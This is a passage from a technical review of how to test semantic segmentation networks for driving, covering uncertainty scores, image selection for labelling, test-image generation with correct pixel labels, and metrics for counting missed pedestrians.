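Newer work on choosing which images to label focuses more on objects. *Single-Pass Object-Focused Data Selection* (2024) uses large, general-purpose vision models to find the objects in unlabelled images, then picks images that together show a wide range of objects from every class. The method is meant for training compact networks that fit into cars and mobile robots, and it consistently beat random selection when choosing the first images to label. The large models can also draft labels, so the choice becomes more about which images a person should spend time on.

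## Do simpler signals predict segmentation errors as well?

Kim and colleagues showed that surprise predicts which images Hyundai's network segments badly, but they didn't check whether the network's own confidence predicts this as well. Confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates class probabilities for every pixel. It also doesn't require the training data. On classifiers, confidence performed better than surprise adequacy in Weiss and Tonella's experiments but worse in those by Zhang and colleagues. On a segmentation network, the tester also has to combine thousands of pixel scores into one.

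### Three scores for one pixel

Softmax is the step that turns a pixel's class scores into probabilities, although these are only the network's own estimates. Three common scores measure how far the network is from certainty at a pixel with probabilities *p*:

- **Maximum softmax probability** is the largest *p*. Subtracting it from 1 gives a measure of uncertainty.
- **Entropy** is −Σ *p* log *p*, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes have equal shares.
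- **DeepGini** is 1 − Σ *p*². If someone drew two labels at random according to the probabilities, this would be the chance that they differ.

The table applies the scores to three pixels in a network with three classes.

| Pixel | Road | Vehicle | Person | 1 − largest | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
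| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

A is the safest pixel by all three scores. At B, the network gives road and vehicle similar probabilities and person almost none. At C, it favours road more clearly, but every class remains plausible. B is the most doubtful pixel when judged by the largest probability, while C is the most doubtful by entropy and DeepGini.

The choice of formula seems to matter little in practice. *DeepGini* uses squared probabilities because they are easier to compute than entropy, which it describes as almost equivalent. When Weiss and Tonella repeated its experiments with 32,200 trained classifiers, entropy and the largest probability did as well as DeepGini.

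The original experiments made surprise look worse than it is. On MNIST, where a perfect order scores 1, DeepGini scored 0.984 and surprise coverage scored 0.658. But the researchers ordered the images by how much surprise coverage each one added. With distance-based surprise, 531 of the 10,000 images were enough to reach maximum coverage, so this method couldn't rank the rest. Sorting by the surprise scores themselves avoids the problem.

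### From pixels to an image

The usual way to score a whole image is to average the uncertainty of all its pixels. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared this with several alternatives:

- The worst-patch score slides a window across the image and takes the highest average in any position.
- The threshold score averages only the pixels above a fixed uncertainty.
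- The quantile score averages a fixed share of the pixels, such as the most uncertain 5%.
- The class score averages the pixels of each predicted class separately and then averages the classes, so a few person pixels can count as much as the whole road.

Like average surprise, the plain average of uncertainty can hide a small object. If an object covers 500 of 172,032 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.9 and the remaining pixels have 0.05, the average is 0.052, the same as for an image with a harmless uncertainty of 0.052 everywhere. The average within a window that fits inside the object would be 0.9.

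The alternatives also have faults. Averaging only the pixels whose uncertainty is above a threshold can lower the score when the network becomes less certain. With a threshold of 0.5, an image with one uncertain pixel at 0.9 scores 0.9, but if another pixel rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score falls to 0.75. The quantile score changes if someone crops out an area of clear sky.

Guarino and colleagues tested these methods on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, mostly medical and biological. On six pairs, the plain average distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones hardly better than guessing. It also ranked lowest for finding badly segmented images. The best method for finding them averaged only the most uncertain pixels, taking as many as there were foreground pixels in the image.

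The evidence is weaker for driving. In the only street-scene pair, a network trained on video game images segmented Cityscapes images, and the plain average did fairly well. The foreground method also doesn't apply directly to street scenes, because almost every pixel belongs to some class of interest. A tester would have to decide whether road and buildings count as background.

### Checking each predicted object

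Scoring each predicted object separately avoids much of this averaging. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, did this in a project with Volkswagen. Their method, meta-classification, uses a second, much simpler model to judge the network's output:

1. Divide the predicted segmentation into segments, which are connected areas with the same predicted class.
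2. For each segment, calculate the average uncertainty, separately for the interior and the border, as well as its size and average class probabilities.
3. On labelled images, check whether each segment overlaps any real object of its predicted class. If it doesn't, its IoU is 0.
4. Train a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability, to predict whether the IoU is 0.

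The second model can then assess segments in new images without labels. Border pixels get their own average because they are usually uncertain even when the object is real.

Rottmann and colleagues tested this on 500 Cityscapes images with two versions of the segmentation network DeepLab. The stronger version predicted 45,194 segments large enough to have an interior, and 11,331 of them overlapped no real object of their class. The table shows how well different methods distinguished these segments from the rest.

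| Method | Stronger network: accuracy | ROC-AUC | Weaker network: accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict overlap | 74.9% | 50% | 58.2% | 50% |
| Average entropy only | 76.3% | 77.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |
| All measurements | 81.9% | 87.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

The combination is clearly better than entropy alone, but it missed 4,480 of the stronger network's 11,331 false segments, and its accuracy implies about 3,700 false alarms. Lowering the decision threshold would catch more false segments but also produce more false alarms. Each segment also counts equally in these figures, whether it is a nine-pixel patch or a bus.

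The researchers also predicted each segment's IoU directly, adjusted so that a segment isn't penalised for parts of an object that other segments cover. The best single predictor was the probability margin, which is 1 minus the gap between the two largest probabilities (0.9 for pixel B and 0.6 for pixel C). Its average over a segment had a correlation of −0.85 with the adjusted IoU, compared with −0.70 for entropy. This is stronger than any correlation in the Hyundai study, but that study ranked whole images and used a different network, so the comparison doesn't show which signal is better.

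Meta-classification can check only segments the network has predicted. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) therefore treats it as a way to find false positives. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no person segment to check, and the surrounding road segment still overlaps real road.

### Rejecting doubtful pixels

Henriksson and colleagues built a model of each class from up to a million correctly labelled training pixels. They rejected a pixel if its 19 class probabilities were too far, in Mahalanobis distance, from the model of its predicted class.

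They then measured the risk (1 − IoU) for the remaining pixels and the pixel coverage:

pixel coverage = pixels kept / labelled pixels.

A pixel coverage of 90% means that the system rejected a tenth of the pixels. This measure is unrelated to neuron coverage, since it doesn't depend on which neurons were active. The tester wants pixel coverage to stay high as the risk falls.

Their three networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, one built on the large network ResNet-101 and one on the small MobileNet. The previous section gave the results for the ResNet version, which handled unfamiliar scenes best. The table shows the share of pixels that each of the other two could keep at a risk of no more than 15%.

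| Test images | PSPNet: IoU | Pixels kept | DeepLab-MobileNet: IoU | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 82% | 99.2% | 80% | 98.2% |
| KITTI-360 | 73% | 86.2% | 71% | 46.4% |
| A2D2 | 59% | 0.3% | 53% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47% | 0.08% | 48% | 0.06% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45% | 0.16% | 42% | 0.01% |

PSPNet had the highest IoU on Cityscapes, so a company that tested only there would have chosen it over the network that did best elsewhere.

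Rejecting half of the pixels does reduce the risk, but a car that treats half the scene as unknown can't do much more than slow down. DeepLab-ResNet's risk on A2D2 fell from 31% to 15.2%, just above the limit. On BDD100K, the risk fell from about 43% to 29%.

Henriksson and colleagues didn't compare their score with the largest probability, so the Mahalanobis calculation may have added little. The comparison would take almost no extra work, since both scores use the same 19 numbers.

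### Which images should people label?

A direct comparison of surprise adequacy and confidence on a segmentation network is hard to find. The closest experiments compare ways of choosing training images. *Best Practices in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation* (Mittal, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) compares random selection, average entropy and Coreset, which picks images whose internal features are far from those of images already chosen. Coreset is therefore related to surprise, but it also avoids choosing near-duplicates. The table shows mean IoU after training on the selected 30% of each collection.

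| Collection | Random | Entropy | Coreset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 58.9% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| A2D2, separate frames | 48.5% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| A2D2, each with the next 5 frames | 47.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| A2D2, each with the next 11 frames | 44.6% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| A2D2, each with the next 21 frames | 44.5% | 46.1% | 46.7% |

Entropy did best on varied images, but Coreset did slightly better on collections with many similar frames. Entropy scores each image separately, so if one frame is difficult, it tends to select the neighbouring frames too. Carmakers' raw footage is more like the repetitive collections than like Cityscapes, whose makers had already picked out varied scenes. However, Coreset's largest advantage was only 0.6 points, averaged over three runs.

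Entropy doesn't always work better than random selection. *Exploring Spatial Diversity for Region-based Active Learning* (2025) selected regions of images to label instead of whole images. Entropy did clearly better than random selection on Cityscapes but worse on another dataset. Spreading out the selected regions improved the results on both.

Ensembles use disagreement between several predictions as the signal. The predictions can come from separately trained networks, or from one network run repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, selecting by dropout disagreement reached 61.9% on Cityscapes and 52.8% on the separate A2D2 frames, practically the same as selecting by entropy from a single run. In *Large-Scale Visual Active Learning with Deep Probabilistic Ensembles* (2018), an ordinary ensemble beat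 random selection by about one point on BDD100K, and an improved ensemble beat it by nearly two.

Finding badly segmented images is closer to what a tester wants. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared a single run of a segmentation network with 38 ways of combining several runs, on Cityscapes and a set of simulated driving scenes. The combinations used dropout, altered copies of the image (such as mirrored ones) and earlier video frames. Altered copies were often best for semantic segmentation, but a single run was often best for the harder task of also separating individual objects. No combination reliably improved on a single run across datasets and network designs, and combining runs adds computation. Three dropout runs each for an image and its mirrored copy, for example, make six runs in total.

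A tester could reasonably start with confidence from a single run, pooled by object or class, and add a rule against choosing near-duplicates. Surprise would be worth the extra work only if it beat that baseline on the company's own images. The company should run this comparison on test images, because an image that is useful for training isn't always one that the network gets wrong.

### Errors made with confidence

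Suppose a network gives the pixels of a pedestrian a probability of 0.99 for road and 0.005 each for vehicle and person. The uncertainty is 0.01 when measured as one minus the largest probability, 0.02 by DeepGini and 0.06 by entropy. No formula that uses only these probabilities can distinguish the pedestrian's pixels from real road pixels with the same probabilities. Softmax also cannot represent the case where none of the classes fits.

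Better calibration doesn't remove this problem. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated network that was 99% confident at each of 172,032 pixels would still get about 1,720 wrong. Errors cluster, so those pixels could all belong to one pedestrian.

Guarino and colleagues found such cases, which they call silent failures, in images of stained tissue. They handled them better by combining several pooled scores and flagging images whose combination was unusual compared with familiar images. This can flag an image whether the network's certainty is unusually high or unusually low. But a pedestrian who blends completely into the road wouldn't change the combination enough to be flagged.

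Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, argue that a tester should look at the activations inside the network instead. They alter an image slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and measure how much the activations change. On one MNIST classifier, 81.8% of the images they selected were misclassified, about 20% more than with the methods they compared. The candidate images had been made with the same kinds of alteration, which may have helped. This approach can also miss errors, because a pedestrian who barely affects the activations won't stand out.

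### Why suspicious images give the wrong average

Selecting inputs that the network often gets wrong is useful for debugging but makes the network look much less accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a LeNet-5 classifier that was 98.7% accurate on MNIST. It was about 48% accurate on the inputs chosen by distance-based surprise and about 58% accurate on those chosen by DeepGini. Across their experiments, accuracy on the selected inputs differed from the true accuracy by 73 points for distance-based surprise, 36 for DeepGini and 2 for random selection.

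*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* describes CES as a method for estimating accuracy rather than exposing faults early. CES chooses inputs that resemble the whole test set, but its estimate was off by 5 points, and random selection did better.

A company can look for errors and estimate the average with the same labels if it also samples ordinary images and weights the results. Suppose it has 10,000 images, 2,000 of them suspicious. It labels 200 random images from the suspicious group and 100 from the rest. If the average vehicle IoU per image is 0.4 in the suspicious group and 0.9 in the rest, the plain average over the labelled images is

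(200 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.9) / 300 = 0.57.

Each labelled suspicious image stands for 10 images, and each ordinary one for 80. Weighting them accordingly gives

(200 × 10 × 0.4 + 100 × 80 × 0.9) / 10,000 = 0.80,

which is the correct average. In general, the weight of an image is 1 divided by its chance of selection. For an IoU calculated over the whole test set, as in Cityscapes, the company should apply the weights to the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives before dividing.

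Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy without such weights. This probably explains part of DeepEST's 23-point error on classifiers, since DeepEST deliberately samples likely failures more often. Weighting can't help if the company labels only suspicious images, because the ordinary images, which contain most of the confident errors, then have no chance of being selected.

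## How can test images for segmentation come with correct pixel labels?

Because fine labels take so long to draw, a test generator is far more useful if it produces them along with the image. This is easy for a classifier, because the label "car" stays correct when the car moves, but a segmentation label map has to change with the image. Suppose a car fills a rectangle 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and a generator shifts it 20 pixels to the right without updating the labels. A network that labels the new image perfectly will get a car IoU of only 0.82, because its labels and the old ones overlap on 180 × 100 = 18,000 car pixels, out of 220 × 100 = 22,000 in either.

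If a change such as mirroring or rotation affects the whole image, the tester can apply the same change to the label map. Changing what is in the scene is harder. A generator can edit the image and the labels together, take the labels from a simulator and make an image to match, or make only changes that should leave the old labels correct.

### Pasting objects into labelled photographs

semSensFuzz, the method that Woodlief and colleagues developed, cuts cars and people out of labelled street scenes and pastes them into other scenes. The label map gives the outline of each object, so the program can paste the same outline into the other scene's label map. It can also recolour a car, which leaves the labels unchanged.

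The researchers started from 3,475 labelled Cityscapes images. They removed 42 on which the highest-ranked network scored below 95%, because a failure there would reveal little about the edit. From the rest, the program built a resource set, a list of the available cars and people with their outlines and positions. It adds a car as follows:

1. Pick a base image that contains road, and a random car from another image. The car must not be partly hidden, and its longer side must measure at least 100 pixels (50 for a person).
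2. Check the perspective. The program pastes the car at the same pixel position that it had in its own image, so its size will look right if both scenes have the same perspective. It estimates each scene's vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of the road seem to meet, and requires both points to lie in the same quarter of the picture.
3. Check the placement. The lower left corner of the box around the car must be on the road.
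4. Check the brightness. The car's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the area it will cover.
5. If any check fails, try another car. Otherwise, paste the car and its labels.

These checks are rough. Two vanishing points in the same quarter of a Cityscapes image can be hundreds of pixels apart. The program doesn't draw shadows, and it can't detect whether two objects would collide in the real street. In one image, it pasted a car on top of a person walking a dog.

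Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images, 50,000 each with added cars, added people and recoloured cars. They ran the five highest-ranked Cityscapes networks with public code on these images and compared each network's score before and after the edit. The score was roughly the percentage of correctly labelled pixels, and they ignored drops of less than one percentage point. In 750,000 runs they found 1,210 larger drops, which they called inconsistencies, on 884 different images. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280 and new colours 53.

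The pasted object often made the network mislabel something behind it. When a person covered part of a bus, one network labelled the bus as a train. When a car covered part of a truck, the same network labelled much of the truck as building, and its score fell by 23 points. One percentage point of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, so a network could completely miss an added pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 high and still pass.

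The three researchers then looked for false positives, meaning failures on invalid images. They inspected every image that caused a drop of at least five points, plus a tenth of the other images, and rejected an image if any of the three found it invalid.

| Network | False positives, drop of 1–5 points | 5–10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
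| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | – |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | – |

In four of the five networks, the larger drops were more often false. A badly placed car probably confuses a network more than a well-placed one. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers could start with the largest drops, but then many of the invalid images would come first.

EfficientPS had the most inconsistencies (477) and SemSeg the second most (211), although these two networks had the highest Cityscapes scores of the five. Invalid images don't seem to explain this. Even if half of EfficientPS's failures were false, about 240 would remain, more than any other network's total. The researchers think the best networks may be more brittle in some conditions. This is possible, but two networks are not much evidence for a general pattern.

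The researchers tried to build an automatic check for validity by training a classifier on more than 48,000 original and edited images. It learned to recognise edited images but couldn't distinguish the valid ones from the invalid ones, partly because sorting 24,000 edited images by hand for training would have taken too much work.

### Painting a photograph from a simulator's labels

Pasting can only recombine objects and streets that a camera has already recorded. A simulator can show a street from any position, and it supplies exact labels because it computes which object each pixel belongs to. However, its pictures look artificial, so a network trained on photographs may fail on them for reasons that would not arise on real roads.

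*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) presents DESIGNATE, a tool that combines a GAN with Microsoft's AirSim simulator, whose streets resemble American residential areas. DESIGNATE passes AirSim's label map to Pix2PixHD, a GAN trained on Cityscapes to reverse segmentation by generating a realistic street scene from a label map. The label map then serves as the ground truth for the generated image.

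DESIGNATE uses a genetic algorithm to look for scenes that the network labels badly. Each candidate is a position and direction for the simulated car that carries the camera. The algorithm keeps 12 candidates, and over 100 rounds it combines and randomly alters the best of them. It rates each one with two fitness functions, and lower is better for both:

accuracy fitness = the network's IoU for cars on the painted image

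similarity fitness = 1 / (1 + *d*).

Here *d* is the distance to the most similar image already saved, measured in the features of a ResNet-50 classifier. An image identical to a saved one has a raw similarity of 1, and one at a distance of 19 has 0.05. The tool assigns the worst possible value, 2, to images that are too similar. It can still save such an image in place of its closest match if the network does worse on the new image.

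A relevance filter is meant to remove unsuitable scenes by setting their accuracy fitness to 2. It rejects a scene if there are no cars in it, if cars fill 40% of it or more, or if the simulated car is off the road. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the condition on car pixels, but the text has it the right way round.) The filter also rejects a painted image if

IoU on the simulator's picture − IoU on the painted image > 0.1.

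A network trained on photographs should normally do better on the painted image. If it does much worse, the GAN may have left out a car that is in the label map. Attaoui and colleagues chose the limit after looking at painted versions of 1,000 random scenes.

The experiments tested DeepLabV3, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, with ten runs of each method. TACTIC, the main competing method, changes the weather in real photographs but keeps the street the same. The table shows the network's intersection over union (IoU) for cars on the images from each method.

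| Method | Images per run | First quartile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 721 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| DESIGNATE, searching only for low IoU | 893 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 1,190 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Random positions, with the GAN | 1,185 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| TACTIC | 1,100 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The medians are fairly close. A DESIGNATE image scored lower than a random one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The methods differ much more among the worst images. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images scored zero. Searching only for low IoU gave even lower scores, but the images were less varied.

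### Are the zeros the network's errors?

An image scores zero if the network misses the car or if the GAN generates empty road where the label map has a car. The search favours both kinds of image without distinguishing between them, so it may collect the GAN's mistakes as readily as the network's. Attaoui and colleagues don't report how many of the zero-scoring images a person would consider valid.

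Under the filter's rule, a painted image that scores 0 can pass only if the simulator's picture scored 0.1 or less. The network must therefore have failed on both versions of the scene, including the one that definitely contained the car. This makes it less likely that the GAN caused the failure, but doesn't rule it out. The network could have missed the car in the simulator's picture because the picture looked artificial, and in the painted image because the car wasn't there. Some of the cars may also be only a few pixels across, since the filter has no minimum above zero, and a person might not recognise those either.

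DESIGNATE's rule can also discard a real failure, for example when the network scores 0.9 on the simulator's image but misses a correctly drawn car in the generated one.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile with the rule. A quarter of 721 images is about 180 zeros per run, and each should have scored at most 0.1 on the simulator's picture. Yet the version without the GAN, which searched directly for low scores on simulator pictures, found at most about 60 images that scored below 0.21. It would be strange for that search to find only a third as many failures on simulator pictures as a search for something else. The filter may have let through images it should have rejected, in which case more of the zeros could be the GAN's errors.

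The retraining results suggest that most of DESIGNATE's car labels match its images. The researchers added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 original training images, retrained the network and tested it on 500 real Cityscapes photographs. The median car IoU rose from 0.82 to 0.90. It reached only 0.84 with longer training on the original images alone, 0.84 with TACTIC's images and 0.85 with the random painted images. Such a large gain on real photographs would be unlikely if most of the generated labels had marked cars that weren't in the picture, because the network would have learned to label empty road as cars.

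However, the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of scores for the original network on the same 500 photographs. The retraining results give an average car IoU of 0.71 and a low of 0, while the description of the experiment gives an average of 0.801 and a low of 0.65. The retrained network averaged 0.82, a gain of 11 percentage points over the first average or about 2 over the second.

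A simple way to settle the question about the zeros would be to pick 100 of them at random and have people check whether the cars are visible.

### Changing the weather or damaging the image

If only the appearance of a scene changes, the tester can keep the original labels. TACTIC changes the appearance with MUNIT, a GAN that separates an image into a content code for the layout and a style code for things like weather and light. TACTIC keeps the content and searches for styles that cause large errors. In the DESIGNATE study, TACTIC applied night, rain, sun and two kinds of snow to 220 Cityscapes photographs, and the car IoU never fell below 0.67. The IoU may have stayed this high because the scenes still showed the same cars in the same places.

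SegRMT, from Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, imitates a faulty camera instead. Its metamorphic relation is that the segmentation should stay nearly the same after any combination of these changes:

- turning pixels within a region black or white
- blanking whole rows or columns of pixels, or every few rows
- scattering black and white pixels, or adding random noise
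- removing one of the three colour channels, or adding noise to it.

A genetic algorithm decides which changes to use, where and how strongly. To limit the damage, it uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of image quality in decibels (dB). For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / *e*),

where *e* is the root mean square difference between the altered and original values. The fitness of an altered image, which the algorithm tries to maximise, is

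(1 − IoU) × PSNR / 20 if the PSNR is at least 20 dB, and 0 otherwise.

For example, an image with an IoU of 0.1 and a PSNR of 24 dB has a fitness of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An image with an IoU of 0 at 20 dB has a fitness of 1, so the algorithm ranks the cleaner image higher even though that image degrades the segmentation slightly less.

On Cityscapes, SegRMT lowered DeepLabV3's mean IoU from 79.4% to 6.4%, with an average PSNR of 24 dB. Standard adversarial attacks lowered it to between 8.5% and 21.7%, with slightly more visible damage to the images. Mzoughi and colleagues also retrained the network on each kind of image. After retraining on SegRMT's images, it reached 53.8% on such images and between 45% and 68% on the adversarial attacks. The networks retrained on attacks reached at most 10% on SegRMT's images, so a network retrained to resist adversarial attacks can still fail on images with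 missing rows and noise.

The search combined faults to do as much harm as possible, so a score of 6.4% does not show how the network would perform with a typical faulty camera. The quality limit also doesn't guarantee that the labels are still correct. At 20 dB, *e* is 25.5, a tenth of the full range. PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so a program could black out 6.5% of a picture whose pixels have a value of 100 and stay within the limit. That is about five times the share that people take up in Cityscapes, so every pedestrian could disappear while the label map still showed them. Mzoughi and colleagues also restricted how many pixels each change could affect, but they set those limits partly by looking at examples.

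### Editing one object at a time

Recent work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, usually guided by a text description. Ordinary diffusion editors often change more than the tester asked for. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) mentions models that failed to follow instructions as simple as the colour of someone's clothes. If an edit extends past an object's outline, the segmentation labels become wrong.

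*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Gen4Seg, which uses a photograph's existing labels to confine each edit. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model changes one detail of the description, such as "white horse" to "black horse". A diffusion model then redraws the picture, with the label map as an extra guide. For edits to a single object, Gen4Seg restores the original content outside the object's outline at every step. Gen4Seg can also shrink or move an object, changing the labels to match and using the diffusion model to fill the gap. Yin and colleagues score only the object in these images, so mistakes in the newly painted background don't matter much.

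They tested 13 networks on edited versions of Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff, two collections of everyday photographs. The table shows the average mean IoU. "Reconstructed" images went through the diffusion model without an edit.

| Change | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 84.4% | 44.6% |
| Reconstructed | 83.2% | 43.9% |
| Object colour | 80.5% | 41.9% |
| Object material | 60.0% | 39.2% |
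| Weather | 79.6% | 37.5% |
| Style, such as a painting | 76.2% | 35.6% |

The reconstructed images are a good control that many other generators lack. They show that the diffusion model alone lowers the score by about one point, so it can't explain a 23-point drop for material changes. But this control doesn't account for failed edits. Yin and colleagues conclude that material changes do the most harm, which is true for Pascal VOC, but weather and style changes did more harm on COCO-Stuff. A bus made of wood or stone is also not a valid test image for a driving network.

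To remove bad edits, the program rejects whole images that don't match their new description. It also runs a separate segmentation network and ignores any pixel where that network's loss, a measure of its error, is more than twice the average for the class on real photographs. The pixel check can hide real failures, because it would remove most pixels that the separate network gets wrong, and other networks may find the same pixels difficult. For example, if the average loss for cars is 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and the program ignores every car pixel that the separate network gives less than about an 82% probability of being a car.

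People then picked the best images by hand and left out any with people or animals facing the camera, because the model distorts their faces. Leaving these images out makes the benchmark less useful for testing whether a car detects pedestrians.

The choice of edits can also change which networks look robust. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), Mask2Former, a transformer, kept 73% of its original score, and DeepLabV3+, an older convolutional network, kept 76%. In the 2026 benchmark, Mask2Former kept 89% and DeepLabV3 kept 84%. The earlier edits included paper objects and pencil sketches, on which every network did badly.

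Yin and colleagues generated snow, rain, fog and night versions of the Cityscapes driving images. Measured by FID, their snow, rain and fog images were closer to real photographs than those in the other synthetic collections they compared, but their night images were worse than those from an older GAN-based method. Training on the generated images raised one network's mean IoU on real photographs of bad weather and night from 41.5% to 46.7%, and another's from 47.0% to 51.0%. Both networks lost more than four points on ordinary Cityscapes images. The generated images evidently capture useful features of real weather, but these gains don't show that every image has correct labels.

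A more direct check is whether networks that do well on generated images also do well on real ones. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this with scenes from Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, which they fine-tuned on familiar driving images. They found a high correlation between performance on the generated scenes and on real unfamiliar ones. Such images could help a company choose between networks even if some labels are wrong, as long as the errors affect all the networks equally. Yin and colleagues object that this method changes the layout of the street, because it uses the label map and a text description but not the original photograph.

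A realistic image with correct labels can still fall outside the vehicle's operational design domain. The position paper *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) therefore proposes checking every generated image against that domain and generating a new one if it falls outside.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they can add to a test set and in how their labels go wrong.

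| Method | What can be new | Main risk to the labels | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting (semSensFuzz) | Combinations of recorded objects and streets | An object covers something that should be in front of it | 0.1–0.6 seconds per image | Real pixels, but no shadows and sometimes the wrong perspective |
| Simulator and GAN (DESIGNATE) | Any view of the simulated streets | The GAN leaves out or misplaces an object | A simulator, a trained GAN and about 1,200 images per search | Similar to the GAN's training photographs |
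| Simulated camera faults (SegRMT) | Image quality only | Damage hides an object | Up to about 5,000 candidates per search | Plausible faults in unusually harmful combinations |
| Diffusion edits (Gen4Seg) | Colour, material, weather, size and position | The model redraws an outline | Several large models and manual selection | Good for most weather, poor for night and faces |

For finding missed pedestrians, pasting people into existing images is probably the best place to start. A human annotator drew the added person's outline, and no generative model has redrawn it. The tester should count how many of that person's pixels the network finds, because missing one person barely changes the overall score. A simulator is worth the extra effort when the company needs views its cameras have never recorded, and editing existing images is better suited to changing the weather.

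With any of these methods, testers should look at the failures by eye before counting them. Woodlief and colleagues needed only a few seconds to judge an image. At five seconds each, checking all 884 images that caused an inconsistency would take about 75 minutes, whereas labelling that many photographs at the Cityscapes annotators' pace would take more than 1,300 hours. Checking the failures doesn't catch invalid images that the network passed, so testers who want to report a pass rate should also inspect a random sample of the passed images.

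## When does a segmentation error count as a failure?

Even with correct labels, a tester has to decide which errors matter. A segmentation network nearly always gets some pixels wrong, and most of those errors are harmless.

Averages over pixels don't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. Suppose a 512 by 336 image shows two pedestrians, a near one filling 1,800 pixels and a distant one filling 200. A network labels the near pedestrian perfectly, labels the distant one as road, and makes no other mistake. Its pixel accuracy falls by 200/172,032, or about 0.12 percentage points. Its IoU for people is 1,800/2,000 = 0.9, and its mean IoU over 19 classes drops by only about half a percentage point.

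### Thresholds and weights

One alternative is to set a minimum IoU for each class, as Hyundai's engineers advised. An image fails if

IoU*c* < *τc* for any class *c*,

where *τc* is the minimum for that class. A good score on road can then no longer make up for a bad one on people. But one person can still make up for another, since an IoU of 0.9 would pass almost any threshold. The rule also needs an exception for absent classes. On an empty street, a single stray pixel labelled "person" gives an IoU of 0/(0 + 1 + 0) = 0.

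To give small objects more influence, Cordts and colleagues added a second score to Cityscapes, the instance-level IoU:

iIoU = iTP / (iTP + FP + iFN).

Here iTP and iFN are counts of a class's correct and missed pixels, with each pixel weighted by the class's average object size divided by the size of the object it belongs to. If the two pedestrians were the whole dataset, the average size would be 1,000 pixels. Each pixel of the distant pedestrian would count 5 times and each pixel of the near one 0.56 times, so each pedestrian would contribute 1,000 and the iIoU would be 0.5. False positives keep their ordinary weight because they don't belong to any real object. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of only 2, IoU hardly changed but iIoU clearly fell.

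Another approach weights errors by the classes involved. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark of driving scenes in bad weather, arranges the classes in a hierarchy and penalises confusions that involve safety-critical classes by how far apart the two classes are in that hierarchy. The penalty is therefore much larger for mistaking a pedestrian for road than for mistaking one type of vehicle for another.

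### Counting overlooked people

A tester can also score each person separately, but a segmentation network doesn't separate people. It may cover a whole group with one connected patch of "person" pixels. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal therefore use an adjusted IoU:

fIoU(*k*) = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|.

*k* is the set of pixels of one real person, *P* contains every predicted person patch that touches *k*, and *A* contains the pixels of all other real people. The backslash removes *A* from the union. Without this removal, two people of equal size would each score only 0.5 if a single predicted patch covered both exactly. The network has detected a person if fIoU is greater than a threshold *t*, and has overlooked them otherwise.

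Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, applied this to 50 computer-generated street scenes with 893 pedestrians. They also marked three nested areas that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h could reach while braking. The smallest extends 12.5 metres, the distance for an emergency stop. The next extends 25 metres, for normal braking, and the largest extends 50 metres.

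| Area | Pedestrians | fIoU of 0 | fIoU up to 10% | fIoU up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | 893 | 244 | 430 | 659 |
| Within 50 m | 305 | 15 | 31 | 125 |
| Within 25 m | 95 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
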